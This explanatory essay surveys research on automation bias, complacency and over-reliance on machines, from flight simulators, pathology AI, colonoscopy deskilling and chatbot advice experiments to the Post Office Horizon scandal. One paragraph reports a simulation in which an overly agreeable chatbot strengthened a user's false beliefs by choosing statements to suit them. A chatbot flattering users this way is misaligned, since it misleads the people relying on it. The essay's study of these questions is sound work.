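People can compare a machine's answers with other evidence even if they never learn whether those answers were right, but they do this less as the machine proves reliable. Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor a system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is the use of an automated cue in place of other evidence. Both leave the machine's mistakes uncorrected.

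### Missed events and wrong instructions

Failing to check can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, like a doctor who overlooks a tumour that a program left unmarked. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong cue despite evidence against it, like a doctor who treats healthy tissue because the program marked it as cancer.

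In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked for both errors in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a matching experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

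| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the monitor got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six it failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the extra misses came from having the monitor. According to the summary of the 1999 article, people without automation outperformed those with it. In Skitka's figures, this is true only of the events on which the monitor failed. Overall, having the monitor added about eleven correct responses and took away about six. If its users had kept behaving the same way, the monitor would have had to fail on about 20 events in 100 to cancel the benefit.

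The students over-relied on the monitor even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said that the monitor made them more accurate, or relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). But they answered these questions afterwards, so they may have been describing what they had done.

In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs made about as many errors as those working alone. The experiment had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with the co-pilot doing multiplication problems as well as watching the screen. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each message made a clear difference. Warning them about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to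 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the monitor failed to announce. A wrong instruction gives people something to verify, but to catch an unannounced event they have to keep watching the gauges without a prompt.

Professional pilots make both errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing evidence that confirmed the automated cue, which would make their own reports a poor guide to whether they had checked.

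These results are a problem for safety plans and laws that rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can weaken the control a human overseer is supposed to provide.

### Complacency and attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* argues that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do has to neglect something, and it is reasonable to neglect a system that usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching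 the system was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures. Blind faith in the system would probably have made them miss failures in that case too.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. They also pointed out that people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows, so even a record of someone's eye movements can't prove that they checked.

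This account fits Skitka's students less well. The monitor should have freed some of their attention for the joystick, but students who had it kept the marker on the target no better than those who did not, and they did not find the work easier. It is unclear what they did with the attention they saved.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 shows how long people can rely on an automated system without properly checking it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the cable to the ship's satellite-positioning antenna came loose soon after it left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. About 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The officers had plotted its position on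 a chart every hour, but they took the position from the same receiver. Another, independent positioning system on the bridge could have revealed the error. The board listed the officers' over-reliance on automation among the causes, along with poor training and faults in the equipment's design.

### When a check is worth the time

Neglecting a reliable system can be rational. Suppose a worker uses a program to prepare shipping orders. Checking an order takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes 300 minutes to put right. The time that a check can be expected to save is:

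error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

If 2% of orders contain an error, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth the 2 minutes it takes. If the program improves and only 0.5% contain an error, a check saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it takes more time than it saves. Checking breaks even at one error in 120 orders.

When the worker stops checking at that point, more bad orders go out. Five orders in 1,000 leave with an error under the better program without checking, up from four under the old program with checking. The worker still benefits, because the average time spent on checking and repairs falls from 3.2 minutes per order to 1.5.

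The calculation changes when most of the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the customer loses 270 of the 300 minutes and the worker only 30. At an error rate of 2%, a two-minute check saves the worker less than half a minute. Checking saves the worker time only if more than 8% of orders contain an error, although the break-even point for the worker and customer together is still one order in 120. At any error rate between the two, a worker who considers only their own time will skip checks that would save time overall. A benefits clerk faces the same choice when ten minutes spent rereading a file could spare a stranger a month without money.

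The worker also has to guess the error rate. With the old program, a worker who checked 100 orders would have a one in five chance of finding no errors, and might reasonably decide that checking was pointless. After that, the only evidence would come from complaints. With so little new evidence, the worker can keep trusting the program, just as an operator who switches off a controller after a failure can keep distrusting it.

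### Following a robot that has just got lost

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance on robots, the volunteers had just met the robot, so a good record cannot explain their trust in it. Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire for the experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 people, mostly college students, followed a machine marked "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

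While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs and lay in another direction.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed it, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Volunteers began to question its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

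These volunteers followed a robot that had just failed in front of them. This is nearly the reverse of the old fear of robots in Asimov's stories, where crowds distrust robots that have done nothing wrong. Even people who fear a robot may do what it asks. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) describes another team's experiment in which a robot waited outside locked student dormitories and asked people to let it in. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of them opened the door anyway.

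Wagner, who worked on the evacuation experiment, gives several reasons to be cautious about its results. Some volunteers assumed the fire was part of the study, and others saw the smoke but did not feel in danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. When asked afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner suspects they inferred their trust from having followed it.

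The volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot. The corridor they had come through was full of smoke, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still be able to find the exits. The researchers did not test a human guide who had made the same mistakes, so the results cannot show whether people defer more to a robot than to a person in uniform.

People had been much less forgiving in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of virtual mazes with or without a robot guide. According to Wagner, a single failure halved the number who chose to follow the robot when the maze represented an emergency. When people were playing for a small bonus, the drop was only 30%, and some who no longer trusted the robot still followed it because they preferred it to no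 guidance. People may have been less forgiving in the simulations because they had to decide in advance whether they wanted the robot's help, whereas in the smoky corridor the robot was already there, pointing.

Later work suggests that the simulations did not go wrong merely because they were simulations. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a staged evacuation in virtual reality, where a robot again tried to lead people to a distant exit when closer ones were available. People's choice of exit, their speed and their trust in the robot closely matched the results from the real building. But a staged fire may itself be a poor guide to a real one. In a simulated evacuation where a crowd went the other way, Nayyar (2020) found that people were more inclined to follow the robot if it explained itself.

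### Experts with an imperfect program

Medical experts have more reason than students in a corridor to resist a machine's mistakes, because they can compare its answers with their own training. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 of them, nearly all pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

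With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. When they had only ten seconds per image, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But the AI also led them into mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 aided answers, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, matching the AI.

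That 7% is a share of all the answers, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to a larger share of its errors. The AI led them to correct only 29 wrong answers. By this measure, it did slightly more harm than good, although the small difference could be due to chance. An AI can reduce the average error without improving the decision, because many of the improvements may be far from the 25% line.

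Some of the 38 switches may have nothing to do with the AI. Experts who estimate the same image by eye twice sometimes give different answers, and no group in the experiment repeated the task without help. The lack of such a group also means that practice could account for part of the improvement.

Time pressure made switches to a wrong answer worse but not more common. The average error in these cases was 19 points without a time limit and 28 with one. The experts also relied on the AI more when hurried, giving its estimate a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.41.

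Rosbach and colleagues call this reliance an anchoring bias, meaning that people's estimates shifted towards the AI's. But giving the AI's estimate a weight just below 0.5 is about right if the AI is as accurate as the person using it. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although not as far. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so their confidence did not show that they had judged independently.

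Earlier medical studies found similar rates. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which doctors switched from a correct answer to a computer's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite an analysis that found wrong computer advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

### Losing the ability to check

The experts could resist some of the AI's errors because they had learned to judge tissue without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can take this ability away. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but still rely on them to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. These tasks demand the most skill, and the operator no longer gets the daily practice that maintains it. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that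 the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Loss of skill also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose that after a year without practice, the worker with the shipping orders takes 4 minutes to check one and catches only 40% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, each check saves 2.4 minutes on average, less than the time it takes. Checking is no longer worthwhile, even though the program hasn't improved, and the worker has even less reason to practise. Asimov imagined the extreme case in "The Feeling of Power", where people have forgotten how to multiply.

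The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Doctors' skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun using an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The study covered only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648.

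Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall this large, but the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could not rule out seasonal changes or other trends over the six months. If the AI was responsible, it may have changed the doctors' habits. In a separate study, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such a system. Doctors used to waiting for its marks may search less widely without it, even if they can still recognise an adenoma.

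A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

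| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappears in an analysis that accounts for differences between doctors. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the figure mostly reflects the other four.

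The trial does not refute the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using the AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the AI than without it. They may never have depended on it, in which case using it would have done little to their unaided skill. Their results are compatible with no decline, but also with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

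A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian team cites, also found no decline in unaided detection after doctors began using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. But doctors gain experience over three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and the Polish doctors were experienced. Bainbridge was more worried about the next generation. She observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. These studies tested whether doctors lost a skill they already had, but doctors who use an AI from their first examination may never develop it.

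## Deference to AI that converses

A program that marks growths during a colonoscopy does one job, so researchers can count how often it gets it right. A chatbot can answer questions about bowel cancer, a tenancy agreement and a quarrel with a sister in one conversation, and its accuracy on one kind of question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Someone who has asked a chatbot about 100 famous films and received 95 right answers has good reason to believe its next answer about a famous film. That record is almost no help in judging its answer about the colour of a turtle in a little-known cartoon, which will probably read as fluently as the others.

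Users also rarely learn how often a chatbot is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that without this feedback, people may follow a bad adviser as readily as a good one.

Unlike a tool that only outputs a risk score of 73.4%, a chatbot can also give reasons. Reasons help users who can tell a good argument from a bad one, but a language model can argue fluently for a false answer. That fluency may make a chatbot seem knowledgeable. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI relied on it more, although the research did not show that one caused the other.

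### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, because a model trained on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

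In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people without the chatbot declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

The next experiment added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. All participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

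| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no payment | 17 | 28 | 55 | 30 |
| No chatbot, payment | 21 | 33 | 46 | 38 |
| Chatbot, no payment | 1 | 10 | 89 | 76 |
| Chatbot, payment | 2 | 17 | 81 | 74 |

Unpaid participants who had the chatbot attempted 16 more questions in every 100 than those without it, and got 18 fewer right. The chatbot must therefore have led people to answer wrongly some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer questions they would have skipped. Across all the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without the chatbot and 9.2% with it.

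Payment made people consult the chatbot a little less and get more answers right, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. By these figures, a paid participant with the chatbot lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for one without it. Declining all six would have avoided any loss. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payment with every question, and those with the chatbot declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

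Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with the chatbot were on average 74% confident, so they were right to answer given that confidence. Their mistake was being so confident, which they may have learned from using other chatbots that usually answer such questions correctly. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Trusting one of those models in the same way might well have improved people's scores.

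The experiments cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. It is also unknown whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much, though such a reduction would often help people.

Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM Think that the behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted it with how people move only part of the way towards another person's advice. The comparison is loose, because people can partly adjust an estimate of a stranger's weight but not a choice between a green turtle and a red one. Many participants also probably had no answer of their own, and none of them received advice from a person.

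### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a tool a defined part of a task, such as the arithmetic, and stays in charge of the rest. Surrender is therefore a kind of deference, but identifying it requires knowing what the person was thinking, which is harder to establish than what the person did.

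Their three experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

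People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| With access to a chatbot that was right | 71.0% |
| With access to a chatbot that was wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot also reported more confidence in their answers, 77% compared with 65%, although about half of what it told them was false.

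The 80% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on puzzles where it was wrong, and people consulted it on 53% of those puzzles. If it affected only those who consulted it, it led them to miss a right answer they would otherwise have given in about 27% of these consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.53). That is still a lot of harm, but about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

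Shaw and Nave also try to measure surrender directly, using the cases across all three experiments in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They classed 73% as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 20% as offloading, because the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. In the rest, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. They infer how people thought from what they answered, so someone who worked hard on the bat and ball, settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The count also leaves out cases in which someone copied a right answer from the chatbot without reading the explanation.

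A similar problem affects *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they retained. The study interprets this pattern as cognitive surrender "at population scale". Students who let a chatbot do their homework will learn less whether or not they scrutinise its answers, so the decline in learning is weak evidence of whether they do.

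People followed wrong advice less often when they were paid for right answers and given feedback. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. These participants saw the chatbot's errors and were more selective, whereas many of the forecasters studied by Dietvorst and colleagues turned against a useful model altogether. Because the participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

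In another of the experiments, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice and answered correctly just 6% of the time. People who said they trusted AI followed its wrong advice more often, and those who did well on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often ask a chatbot to check a conclusion they have already reached. Whether its agreement should reassure them depends on where it got its information. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they are partly based on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a doctor who does not realise that an AI's recommendation already accounts for the key test results.

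Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The doctor types the result into a chatbot, which also puts the probability at 80%.

If the chatbot had used a separate, equally strong test, the two tests together would give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But it used the same blood test, so the probability is still 80%, and a doctor who now feels 94% sure has counted that test twice.

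Double counting can also reverse a decision. Suppose the doctor has examined the patient too, and found something five times as likely in people without the disease. The odds are then 4 to 5, or 44%, so the patient is probably healthy. The chatbot has only the blood test result and still gives 80%. If the doctor counts that figure as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 5, or 76%, and the doctor treats a patient who is probably well. The doctor would have done better without the chatbot, even though its answer was correct given the blood test alone.

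*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out when an AI's advice makes a person less accurate. In its model, a person and an AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person ignores the overlap and gives the AI's evidence full weight, a weak enough AI reduces accuracy whenever the overlap is above 50%. At an overlap of 90%, the AI needs at least 80% as much evidence as the person before its advice stops reducing accuracy. Someone who gives the AI only half weight loses no accuracy until the overlap reaches 75%, so too little trust can protect people who count evidence twice.

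Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after consulting an AI. They estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. People gave the AI just over a quarter of the ideal weight, and at that weight double counting would do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The data also showed that people did not ignore the overlap completely. Double counting was therefore at most a minor problem for questions like these.

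It may matter more in professional work. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar, radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of what they already knew. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and their performance did not improve on average.

A chatbot's information probably overlaps most with the user's own when people ask about their own lives. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her sister's message was unfair, it may have plenty of general information about family quarrels, but its only information about this one is what she typed. Her account may leave out what she said the day before. If the chatbot agrees that the message was unfair, she learns very little about whether someone who had heard both sisters would agree.

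Chatbots that agree too readily make this worse. Shahid (2026), in *New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional*, describes a simulation in which such a chatbot strengthened a user's false beliefs over a series of conversations. It could do this even with true statements if it chose them to suit the user, and knowing about the bias did not fully protect the user. The user was a mathematical model, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

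### What people ask, and how well they judge the answers

Surveys suggest that many people now take important questions to chatbots. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 report in which more than half of respondents said they used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. Such a steep rise may partly reflect changes in the question or the people asked. The Evidence-Based Investor cites a 2025 survey in which about a third of retail finance customers used AI weekly to manage their money. According to Pew surveys described by MIT News, one in five American teenagers regularly gets news from chatbots.

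These figures show how many people ask, but not how many defer. Someone who asks a chatbot which savings account pays the most, then checks the bank's website, is still making the decision themselves. To measure deference on medical or legal questions, researchers would have to find out what people did after the conversation, such as whether they skipped a doctor's appointment or signed a contract. For personal decisions, much of the evidence is anecdotal. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* describes a journalist's reporting on users who began by asking what to cook or wear and went on to ask about careers, money and relationships.

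There is better evidence that people misjudge what a chatbot does for them. In a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab, people judged whether news headlines and images were real. Conner-Simons reports in *Your brain on AI* that they were initially 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help. By the fourth week they were 15% worse without it than at the start, yet about a quarter felt they had improved. Only 67 people took part, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT*, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

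In another experiment, 500 people solved logic problems like those in law school entrance tests. Half of the participants used a chatbot. Ferra.ru's *Учёные обнаружили, что ИИ делает нас увереннее в своих знаниях* reports that the chatbot improved their results but made them worse at estimating how well they had done. Those who knew most about AI overestimated themselves the most.

Lawyers also have trouble telling which tasks AI helps with, and therefore when to use it. GIPA's *The evidence underneath* describes a 2025 study in which lawyers rated AI about equally helpful on six tasks. The actual benefit varied enormously, and there was none when they drafted a non-disclosure agreement.

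### When following the advice is right

Heavy reliance on AI is not a mistake in itself. In the ChatBench data, people answered 61% of the questions correctly on their own and 82% with an AI. Those who used GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%, so they would have done better on average by accepting all its answers. The argument for deference is strongest in this situation. People followed GPT-4o in 70% of the cases where it disagreed with their first answer. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

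With the weaker Llama model, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the model's reasoning, but the rule could not take it into account. If they are right, reading an AI's reasons helps users catch some of its mistakes, at least on questions they partly understand.

People working with an AI commonly do worse than the AI does alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) summarises a large meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI often made worse decisions than the better of the two working separately. However, a combination can fall short of that demanding standard and still do much better than the person alone.

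Even Shaw and Nave's results are less damning than the word "surrender" implies. With a chatbot that was right on half the puzzles, people would solve about 51%, compared with 46% alone. By the same figures, if people kept using the chatbot in the same way, it would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles before access to it lowered their average score. In the film experiments, the chatbot was wrong nearly every time, and people's accuracy fell sharply.

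Whether people gain from following a chatbot therefore depends mostly on how accurately it answers their questions. Current models are considerably more accurate than GPT-4o, which strengthens the case for following them. But average accuracy weights every question equally. A chatbot that is right about 99 recipes and wrong about one dose of a heart drug is 99% accurate, and a person who followed it every time could still end up in hospital.

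## How courts and public agencies came to presume the machine right

People who follow a chatbot's advice about a drug risk their own health, but when a court or public agency follows a machine, the risk usually falls on someone else, who may never have agreed to rely on it. An organisation can also follow a machine that few of its staff believe.

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to detect overpayments. The program calculates that a man owes £3,000, and his file records this as a debt without recording how sure the office is. The office writes to tell him to pay or explain why the figure is wrong, but only the office and its supplier can see how the program calculated it. The official handling his case thinks the figure looks odd. If she cancels the debt and it turns out to be real, the office loses £3,000 and her name is on the cancellation. Nobody will ask her why she followed the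 procedure, even if the man pays money he does not owe.

The official's opinion of the program hardly matters under these incentives. Even if she thinks the debt is 90% likely to be false, cancelling it carries a 10% risk of blame, while leaving it carries almost none. Unless she is practically certain, cancelling it means taking a risk for a stranger. The Polish job-centre clerks who seldom overrode a profiling program were in much the same position. Every official in such an office could doubt the program, and the office would still treat each output as true.

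### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable for any money that Horizon showed as missing, though sometimes that money had never existed. In one fault described in a 2019 High Court judgment, a branch received £8,000 in cash, but repeated presses of a key recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

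The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Subpostmasters complained almost from the start, yet for all practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

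The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 people went to prison. Thousands more had to cover losses that were not real, and some went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry could not establish the cause of these deaths but considers a connection a real possibility.

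The number of convictions should have raised doubts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts it at more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a sixfold or sevenfold rise in the annual rate. Faulty software was an obvious alternative to a sudden wave of dishonesty among people whom the Post Office had chosen to handle its money. The rise did not prove that Horizon was faulty, because a better accounting system might have exposed thefts that paper records had hidden.

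Horizon could have been right nearly all the time and still have been poor evidence of theft. Suppose that in one year subpostmasters steal at 50 of 10,000 branches. The software correctly shows those shortfalls, but it also invents shortfalls at 50 honest branches. Its accounts are right at 99.5% of branches. Yet a court sees only the subpostmasters with a shortfall, and half of them are innocent.

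Those people had strong reasons to plead guilty. Prosecutors often charged them with both theft and false accounting, which usually meant signing accounts they knew did not balance. The inquiry thinks most defence barristers would have advised that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably did not. According to a passage quoted in infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, each successful prosecution seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. This was circular, because the prosecutions had used Horizon's figures as evidence.

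Judges and juries mostly deferred to the computer, as did subpostmasters who came to believe that they or their staff must have made a mistake. Employees who knew about the faults and kept quiet were instead protecting the organisation, and they could do so for years because other people were ready to believe the computer.

About 555 subpostmasters sued together, and in 2019 the High Court accepted their main contentions. The Post Office paid them £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Parliament later took the extraordinary step of quashing convictions through a statute that took effect on 24 May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

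The question of who was to blame is still open. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams (2026), said in July that he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was "still some months away" from finishing. He had begun warning the people and institutions he intends to criticise. The volumes had still not been published at the end of November. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police were focusing on 15 suspects at that point and had interviewed 12 of them under caution.

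### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer's output was admissible only if the party relying on it could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. That party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made the output inaccurate.

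Lawyers found the rule a nuisance. In a 1997 House of Lords case about drink-driving, the clock on a breath-testing machine was wrong, but nobody had shown that its alcohol reading was. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, remarked that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly. In the same year the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000, as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches, the courts fell back on an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly.

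Lord Hoffmann's remark is reasonable for a machine that fails obviously. A person whose bathroom scale reads 900 pounds can see that it is broken. But Horizon usually gave correct balances, and a false shortfall looked exactly like a real one.

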